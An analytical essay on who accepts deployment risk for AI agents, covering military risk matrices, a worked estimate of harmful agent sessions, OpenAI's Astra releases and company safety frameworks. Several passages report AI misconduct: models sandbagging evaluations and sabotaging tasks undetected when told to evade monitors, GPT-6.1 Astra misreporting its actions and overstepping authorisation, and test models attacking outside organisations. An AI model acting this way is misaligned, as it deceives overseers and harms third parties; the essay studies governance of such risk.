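The level of a risk then determines who may accept it. Under the 2013 procurement rules quoted by NDIA (2014), the programme manager accepts low and medium risks. (A military programme manager normally runs the programme, unlike the coordinators at AI companies.) Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. Only the component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a service such as the Army, may accept a high risk.

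According to the passage of the standard that AcqNotes reproduces, a representative of the users must also formally agree before a serious or high risk is accepted. The people who will fly the aircraft therefore have a say in whether its remaining dangers are tolerable. This is harder to arrange for AI agents, because the people an agent harms may not be its users. For example, the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during testing had no representative in the decision to run those tests.

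An acceptance holds only for a particular configuration, way of operating and environment, as another NDIA briefing explains, so one hazard may need several acceptances over a system's life. If accident reports or user feedback later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk.

Under the matrix, changing a catastrophic hazard's probability rating from "remote" to "improbable" lowers its risk from serious to medium, and the programme manager may then accept it without asking anyone more senior. This is a weakness because the rating is a judgement, and the programme manager may have a delivery date to meet. A company that borrows this system should let its evaluators choose the rating.

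### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, bases the level of approval for some weapons on the kind of system rather than on a risk rating. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers need a senior review in addition to the standard one. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve the weapon before formal development starts. Before anyone fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

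A programme cannot avoid these officials by rating an accident as improbable, though it can still argue that its weapon falls outside the directive. The early approval is also useful because it lets senior people refuse an idea before the military has spent years and a large budget on it.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It is unclear how often the review has been used. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted an official statement implying that no weapon had yet been through it, either because none had needed review or because those that did had received waivers. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. The review looks carefully designed, but there is little public evidence of how it performs.

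The 2023 procedure may also have changed already. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary about the danger of a revision that compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The deadline for the update fell in early September, so the 2023 procedure is best read as the last well-documented version.

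Refusing to approve a system can also create risk. In a memo signed on 28 September, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying anti-drone systems alongside the risk of using them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. That is sensible when the alternative is to face a drone attack with no defence. But the memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request, and the summary mentions no equivalent for approvals. Officials who must justify only rejections have a small extra reason to approve requests, so an acceptance record should give reasons in both cases.

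### An agent that runs 2,000 sessions a day

At 2,000 sessions a day, the invented company's agent runs 730,000 sessions a year. Suppose the builders estimate that one session in a million causes serious harm, meaning it destroys customer records the company can't restore. The expected number of such events is 730,000 × 0.000001, or 0.73 a year. If every session is equally dangerous and independent of the others, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−0.73), or about 52%.

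If the monitor stops 90% of harmful sessions, the expected number that get through falls to 0.073 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year falls to about 7%.

"One in a million" and "52% a year" are the same estimate, but an executive in a hurry would probably respond to them differently. The choice of figure could also change who signs off on the risk. Someone using the military matrix might rate a one-in-a-million event improbable and an event with a 52% chance this year probable. For a catastrophic harm, the programme manager could accept the risk if it were rated "improbable", but a "probable" rating would send it to the most senior authority. A probability rating therefore has to state whether it covers one session, one year or the whole deployment.

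The bigger problem is that the tests behind the one-in-a-million figure can't establish a rate that low. The evaluators ran 100,000 sessions and saw no serious harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. The tests therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower ones. (Statisticians call the shortcut for this the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound after n clean trials at about 3/n.) At 3 in 100,000, the company would have about 22 serious events a year before monitoring and about two after it.

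The same tests are also consistent with no events ever occurring, so the 22 isn't a forecast. To directly support a rate of one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million clean sessions. At 2,000 sessions a day, that would take just over four years.

All of this assumes that sessions are independent, and they usually aren't. They share a model, a set of instructions and a password, so one flaw can affect many of them. Anthropic's six bad test runs, for example, came from three misconfigured exercises. If harm always came in batches of 100 sessions, the average would still be 0.73 harmful sessions a year, but there would be one batch about every 137 years. The chance of harm in any given year would fall below 1%, but a single batch could put the company out of business. Shared causes also weaken the tests, since running 100,000 sessions on one configuration provides little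 evidence about what happens when somebody changes it.

The calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble live ones, which the evaluation gap makes doubtful, and that the monitor catches 90% of whatever happens. The 90% figure comes from a test in which the monitor caught 45 of 50 planted attacks. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%, and the range applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If the agent hides what it is doing in its most harmful sessions, the monitor will miss a larger share of them. The monitor also has to detect a harmful action, such as a deletion, in time to prevent it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened.

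So the executive shouldn't accept the risk as 7%. That figure assumes the builders' estimate is right, but the test results are also consistent with a rate 30 times higher. It is more useful to look for figures that the company can change without waiting four years. At 20 sessions a day, even the highest rate consistent with the tests would produce about 0.22 events a year before monitoring and 0.02 after. Backups under separate credentials would help more, provided someone has shown that they can be restored. Most deletions would then take an afternoon to repair and no longer count as serious harm, regardless of how often the agent misbehaves.

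A reasonable decision would be to refuse the draft record and approve 20 sessions a day for 90 days, on condition that the restore test comes first. That would add only 1,800 sessions, far too few to estimate the rate of rare disasters with much precision, but they would show whether live work resembles the tests.

### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made two release decisions in September 2026 that show how much an outsider can learn from public information. In August, after early tests, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that, while it investigated, OpenAI paused any work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

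On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

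According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days. Advanced cybersecurity work would start with a small group of testers and later expand to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model when it appears to be doing something unauthorised.

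OpenAI published a good deal of evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, about 85 of every 1,000 such attempts would get past Astra's own refusals and have to be stopped by other safeguards. OpenAI also ran "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. Even if Astra had passed 300, its true rate of attack could still be about 1 in 100, by the rule of three.

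OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch two days later, contains the most candid disclosure: Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, the company was accepting a more capable model that it was less able to monitor, and it deserves credit for publishing that.

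Measured against the draft record above, the public case for Astra has strong evidence, states its scope and conditions fairly clearly, and discloses at least one large uncertainty. It lacks an expiry date, an overall estimate of the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted that risk. OpenAI's internal file may contain all three.

Much of the evidence about Astra's behaviour is also a comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an improvement, but if people give the new model four times as much work, the total number of such incidents roughly doubles. A comparison with the last model can therefore show that a release is acceptable only if the last model's risk was below the acceptable limit by some margin.

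### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Much less has been published about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

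Other details came from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, and outlets that repeated its account. They say the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the report didn't identify them. Without the evaluations' names, scores or pass marks, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

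NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model had improved on "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the failure, because an agent that keeps trying after the permitted methods have failed will sometimes find one that isn't permitted. However, OpenAI has published nothing that establishes that this happened here.

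An agent's failure to report its work accurately seems a better reason to refuse the risk than its mistakes. An executive can accept an agent that makes mistakes if people find them and adjust its limits. When the agent's reports are unreliable, operators find fewer of its mistakes, and every later decision about the agent is based on worse evidence.

The refusal had a visible downside because it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, but the company had other models to offer. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and had more on the way. It also quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The refusal therefore settles only the question of release. If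 employees keep using GPT-6.1 Astra, somebody has to accept that risk separately, and OpenAI's public statements don't show whether anyone has. The statements also don't name the person who made the release decision, which Jain explained but may not have made.

### Can anyone put a number on misbehaviour?

Some people would object to the whole session calculation. A valve wears out at much the same rate whether or not an inspector is present, but a misaligned agent, one that pursues something other than what people intended, may behave well in every test and badly the first time it comes across an unguarded password. "One in a million" is then an average over whatever situations the evaluators happened to choose, not a property of the agent, and one new situation can invalidate it.

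People also drop the caveats from estimates as they report them up the company. The builders know that their estimate is a guess, but the executive sees "7%" on a slide and may treat it like a measurement. Anyone who needs a smaller figure can halve the estimate by assuming that the monitor stops 95% of harmful sessions instead of 90%, and that assumption is very hard to disprove.

The usual reply is that an executive who leaves out the number still accepts some level of risk. An executive who approves 730,000 sessions a year, but would have refused if told to expect 22 disasters a year, is assuming that the true rate is well below 3 in 100,000. Writing that assumption down lets other people challenge it. Replacing the number with a word doesn't help much, because choosing "improbable" over "remote" makes the same assumption less precisely.

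The reply is most persuasive when the executive starts from the limit on losses and works backwards. Suppose the company will tolerate one serious loss in ten years. If a monitor stops nine in ten harmful sessions, that limit allows one harmful session a year, or about one in every 730,000 sessions. The tests rule out only rates at least about 22 times higher. The executive can then ask what other evidence covers the remaining factor of 22. Perhaps the agent can't reach most of the records, or perhaps there is no such evidence.

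This only partly answers the objection, because it shows that every approval implies some belief about the rate, but not that anybody is good at forming such beliefs. Two careful evaluators could disagree by a factor of a thousand about how often an agent will deceive its users, and have no test that would settle it. MIL-STD-882E has separate criteria for software, presumably because engineers had similar difficulty estimating how often a program will fail.

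A single percentage can also hide the most useful finding. Astra did not misbehave in the honeypot tests, but it could evade monitors when told to. Averaging those results would give a reassuring number and obscure the warning that monitoring is becoming a weaker source of evidence.

Numbers are more reliable for things people can count, such as sessions, records the agent can reach and hours needed to restore a backup. For the agent's own conduct, the record should give a range and explain what would have to be true for the high end to be right. If nobody can defend even a range, the executive can still approve a deployment, but it should have few sessions, little access and an early expiry date.

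## How AI companies assign the decision

In the invented company, one executive read the file and made the decision. Real AI companies divide that work among safety staff, advisory groups, chief executives and boards. Most of what outsiders know about this division comes from the companies' safety frameworks, which are published documents explaining how they intend to manage severe risks. METR lists accountability among the elements these frameworks share, though it describes companies' "intentions" to set up oversight rather than oversight it has seen working.

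Companies differ in who prepares the evidence, who advises, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and whether the rules cover models that only the company's own staff use. OpenAI has the fullest public account of these arrangements because its Preparedness Framework includes an appendix on decision-making.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others.

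Their recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

OpenAI's advisory group depends heavily on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

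There is a decent reason for that last rule, since the chief executive shouldn't have to wait for a meeting before restricting a model that is attacking somebody's network. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases, and the rule also applies to decisions that increase risk. If the group asked for another week of tests on a new agent, leadership could release it that afternoon and still be following the framework. A narrower rule would let leadership act alone to restrict a model, but not to release one.

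The group does have the final say on some smaller matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also settles staff disagreements over whether to publish an incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November account of its safeguards. Deciding coverage is probably the most important of these powers, because a model outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report.

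Only the board ranks above the chief executive in this process. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. However, the framework doesn't require anyone to tell the committee about a decision before a launch. If the directors object after the launch, they can withdraw the model but can't undo a cyberattack it has already helped someone carry out.

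OpenAI's framework requires reports but doesn't name the team that prepares this evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team. OpenAI could comply with the framework in either case. Dividing the work might improve it, since people close to the builders know more about the model, but they may also share the builders' deadlines.

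### Models that never leave OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents that substantially extend what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. A model with "High" cyber capability also needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", so someone at the company has to decide whether 50 engineers with access to the code repository would count.

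*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written in 2025, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use. It also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. One leader might insist on strong evidence that a monitor catches 99% of sabotage and another might accept a few encouraging tests, yet both could report that they had sufficiently minimised the risk.

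The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a model's classification can determine which rules apply to it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and that it was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The rules for external release therefore didn't apply, and the rule for large-scale internal deployment probably didn't either. But if the model had "Critical" cyber capability, version 2 required adequate safeguards even during development.

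Two outside critics thought it did. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI read the framework the same way and asked whether OpenAI disputed the classification. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about it.

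The critics had no access to the test results. One part of the Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a standard that one successful attack might not meet. An alternative part, which could be easier to meet, covers novel attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a high-level goal. Only OpenAI had enough evidence to determine whether the definition was met, and a finding of Critical would have required it to restrict its own research.

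### A second framework, and a rewrite still to come

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix for details of deployment decisions, so the chief executive or a delegate still makes them.

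The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer framework sets a lower threshold and includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The newer framework makes stronger record-keeping commitments. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. Those conditions are similar to the expiry entry in the invented company's acceptance record. For its most capable models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the published report. It may skip the update if, for instance, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

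The document applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. In Europe, a second board is responsible for oversight. It is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary legally responsible for the company's models there.

In version 2 of the older framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. If a model did reach that level, the guidance was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

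That guidance became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule out that it has, so a cautious reader would have counted Astra as Critical from that day.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and held back its largest planned training run, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributed the urgency to the Hugging Face attack, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting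 the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite by early December, three months after it began releasing Astra. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework for its training safeguards. Its November account of the three stages describes current practice, in which the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee have their familiar roles, but doesn't replace version 2.

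So OpenAI seems to have accepted the risk of its first Critical model under a published framework that it had expected to update before then. It may have agreed on a detailed Critical standard internally, and it published a good deal about Astra's safeguards. But outsiders can't compare those safeguards with a standard fixed beforehand, and, as with the evaluators' pass marks, a standard written after the results is much easier to meet.

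### Anthropic's scaling officer and the end of the pause pledge

Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assigned the decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior manager in charge of putting the policy into practice. They received the evidence and determined whether the safeguards were sufficient. If they decided to proceed, they shared the decision and the report supporting it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

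The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its directors. This gives them great influence over who runs the company, but influencing an imminent launch would be slow, because they would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace them with directors who would. The board can act faster through its ordinary authority over the chief executive.

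Requiring two people to agree should prevent some mistakes. If the chief executive is impressed by a model but the scaling officer knows what the evaluators didn't test, they at least have to discuss it. The arrangement is weaker if the officer is as committed to the launch as the chief executive, or would lose the job for refusing.

Version 3 took effect in February 2026 and changed what these executives have to decide. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to holding back when it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a list of complaints included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't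 provide enough assurance about the risk.

Executives had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough under the old pledge, and now they also have to judge how far their company is ahead of its rivals. This is harder to answer honestly, because it depends on rivals' unreleased models and because a company that wants to continue has a reason to see its lead as small.

The case for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it, leaving the world no safer. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker when several companies make it. If each reasons this way about the others, none stops, even if all would prefer to.

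OpenAI's rules let it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception fairly narrow, although OpenAI again judges whether they are met.

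Anthropic now relies more on publishing its reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument about misalignment as a series of claims that readers can challenge one at a time. One is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Another is that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through external use. If that is right, a framework that applies only at public release misses the more dangerous setting for those kinds. The report covers internal use and describes a review before internal deployment.

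It also contains a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. That review may find errors with little effort, but it shouldn't count as independent. According to a heading in thezvi's post, METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method of a risk report. Knowing both is useful to the executive making the decision, because a correct conclusion reached by a weak method may not hold for the next model.

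Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

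A dated goal is easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared it complete. Missing the date wouldn't by itself have stopped a launch, whereas the old pledge attached a consequence to a lack of safeguards.

Anthropic has kept changing the policy since February, and by August it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, as well as the governance and review of risk reports. Moving a threshold can have the same effect as approving a deployment, so it matters who can move one. Anthropic's board must approve changes, according to the company's job posting for an RSP programme manager. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides, so the leaders bound by the rules can also change them unless the board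 intervenes.

Anthropic also has a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin criticises for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. A company can therefore review internal models under its own policy but leave them out of the document it writes for regulators, so whether its framework covers internal use depends on which document is meant.

The table compares the two companies. Where it describes version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the arrangement may have changed under version 3.

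| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Unnamed teams, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in periodic risk reports; a programme manager gathers the reviews before each launch |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints | Internal reviewers, with outside reviewers for some reports |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2) |
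| Who can reverse it? | The board, under an express power | The board, through its authority over the chief executive; the Trust can elect most directors |
| Are internal models covered? | Yes, if an agent substantially extends AI capability, with further rules for large-scale use | Yes, in the risk reports and a review before internal deployment |

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and five others

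Other companies' frameworks tend to be briefer about who decides. The arrangements below come from editions published around 2025. Some have probably changed, because California and the EU now expect documents of this kind.

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give the decision to senior managers. At Microsoft, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who may delegate the decision. Staff must argue in the recommendation that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. At Amazon, a result above a danger threshold goes to the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

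Amazon's list of recipients is sensible because their interests differ. The senior vice president probably wants the model to launch, while the security chief will have to respond if somebody misuses it. A single executive would have to seek out both views.

Google DeepMind and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, rely more on committees. At Google DeepMind, a governance body reviews the safety case for a model that has reached one of the critical capability levels in the company's framework. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board that includes its chief responsible AI officer and its general counsel. Members of a standing committee remember earlier decisions, which helps when someone repeats a weak argument, but a committee can also make it unclear who approved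 what.

Like the US military, NVIDIA requires higher-level approval for higher risk categories. Models in the top category go to an independent committee. As with the military's matrix, whoever chooses the category strongly influences the level of approval required.

xAI planned to appoint risk owners for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That addresses a different problem from the others, since a risk owner has work to do on the days when nobody is launching anything.

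### How 12 frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each framework received a percentage on each criterion, and its overall score was a weighted average of these percentages.

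The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another, but even a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

Ten of the 12 companies scored 50% or more on protocols for go/no-go decisions, but nine scored 25% or less on risk ownership. At least seven companies must be in both groups, so most of the 12 described the launch decision reasonably well but barely described who would manage each risk before and after it.

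One likely reason is that a launch is a single event, and a company needs a procedure for it anyway. Risk ownership is harder to write down because someone has to stay responsible for a risk, such as the theft of model weights, even when the company reorganises. A framework can have an excellent approval procedure and still allow something like the unchecked network in Anthropic's tests.

The contrast was sharper for management risk committees, where G42 scored 90% and the median was zero, meaning that at least seven of the 12 companies scored zero. G42 isn't usually counted among the leading developers, so its score suggests that a company can have a well-organised committee without having one of the most capable models.

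A zero means that the document earned no credit on that criterion, but the company may still have a committee that meets regularly and has never appeared in a public document. A score of 90% rates how well a committee is described, and that committee may rarely meet. The weights also involve judgement. If a reader cares mainly about whether someone can stop a dangerous launch, a company's overall score may be less useful than its scores on two or three of the 65 criteria.

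The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, publishes an AI Safety Index with a risk-governance indicator that also covers how companies' frameworks allocate responsibility. Agreement between the two assessments would suggest that the documents have been read correctly, but it wouldn't be independent evidence of what happens in the meetings, because both rely on much of the same material.

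At least two of the companies have changed their documents since the study appeared in December 2025, so its scores are best treated as a snapshot of that year. Anthropic moved to version 3 of its policy, and OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's addition might earn credit for recording why a risk is acceptable, but it would do less for risk ownership. It makes two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance in the US and the EU, rather than a person who could be asked whether a backup has been tested.

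### What the companies did

Some companies have recently been more cautious than their published commitments required. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports a delay of at least six weeks. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work, and the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

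Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic paused for a while nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, so someone scoring only the document would have seen that the pledge was gone but missed the pause itself.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some delay for safety. It is weaker evidence about the system for making decisions, because a chief executive can also decide against a delay, and a company can announce a delay that suits it without disclosing the concerns it overruled. The old pledge was meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards weren't ready and the company badly wanted to continue.

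OpenAI's conduct is also mixed. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and held up valuable training runs, although leadership had the power to proceed in both cases. But at the time of the Hugging Face attack, the company had a framework that covered internal agents and listed sandboxes and monitoring among its possible safeguards. The framework also had a clear procedure for accepting residual risk, which could help only if someone recognised that the evaluation needed it.

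A record of disagreements would be more informative than another framework. It could show how often advisers recommended against a deployment, how often the chief executive went ahead anyway, and what happened afterwards. Even a count without names would help, because if a company's advisers had objected to none of 40 launches, either the launches were very safe or the advisers were ineffective.

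OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish the reasons for its decision, but it makes no such promise about the group's recommendation, so the public may not learn whether the group agreed.

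## Whether someone outside the delivery team should be able to block a deployment

OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations and its chief executive decides, while version 2 of Anthropic's policy required a second executive to agree. Neither arrangement clearly gives someone with no stake in the launch the power to block it. Whether anyone should have that power is hard to discuss in general terms because people use "oversight" to mean at least four different powers.

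### Advice, challenge, veto and audit

Suppose an evaluator at the invented company thinks 2,000 sessions a day is far too many for a coding agent with write access to the live database. If she can only advise, the executive making the decision may ignore her without giving a reason. If she can make a formal challenge, the executive must answer her in writing before the agent starts, but the answer can be "I disagree". If she has a veto, the agent stays off until she agrees or someone senior to the executive overrules her. If she can only audit after the fact, she reports in October on whether the executive had good grounds for the decision. The agent has been running for months by then, but her report may change how the executive handles the next deployment.

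*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the ability to stop something counts as control, and that warning, auditing and recommending don't. It gives the example of a rocket launch, where the launch director asks each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without the station having to persuade anyone. It also describes the ability to stop something as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it, and calls for proof that this has happened.

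But they add that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a veto was needed. This suggests that a formal challenge can achieve much of what a veto would. An executive with a weak case may easily overrule somebody in a meeting but struggle to write down why. A veto can also work without being used, since an executive who expects a refusal over untested backups will probably test them before asking. A year with no vetoes could therefore mean that the power works well or that its holder is afraid to use it.

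OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs allow formal challenge through a dissenting report and give each of several senior leaders a veto. Those leaders may also be responsible for the run's success, so they aren't necessarily outside the delivery team.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for managing risk among "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could do the same. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line helps the first with specialist knowledge, and monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which assesses the other two and, unlike them, is not part of management. It reports directly to the board of directors.

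"Internal audit" here means a specific team that reports to the board, rather than any check a company makes on itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, illustrates the difference with two reports to the board. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust the chief risk officer. Without the second report, part-time directors have little to check the executives' account against.

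Schuett places researchers, product developers and the executives above them in the first line, and risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff in the second. Builders, evaluators, operators and programme managers can be fitted in like this:

| Role | Line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | First | Their work creates the risk |
| Operators | First | They run the agent and benefit from its work |
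| Deciding executive | First, at the top | Answers for delivery as well as risk |
| Evaluators on the builders' team | First | They check their own team's work |
| Evaluators on a separate team | Second | They challenge the builders but belong to management |
| Programme manager | First or second | First if responsible for the launch date, second if only gathering evidence and tracking obligations |
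| Internal auditors | Third | They report to the board of directors |

Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only support compliance. If the same test holds for programme managers, Anthropic's launch manager is in the first line and its Responsible Scaling Policy programme manager is probably in the second.

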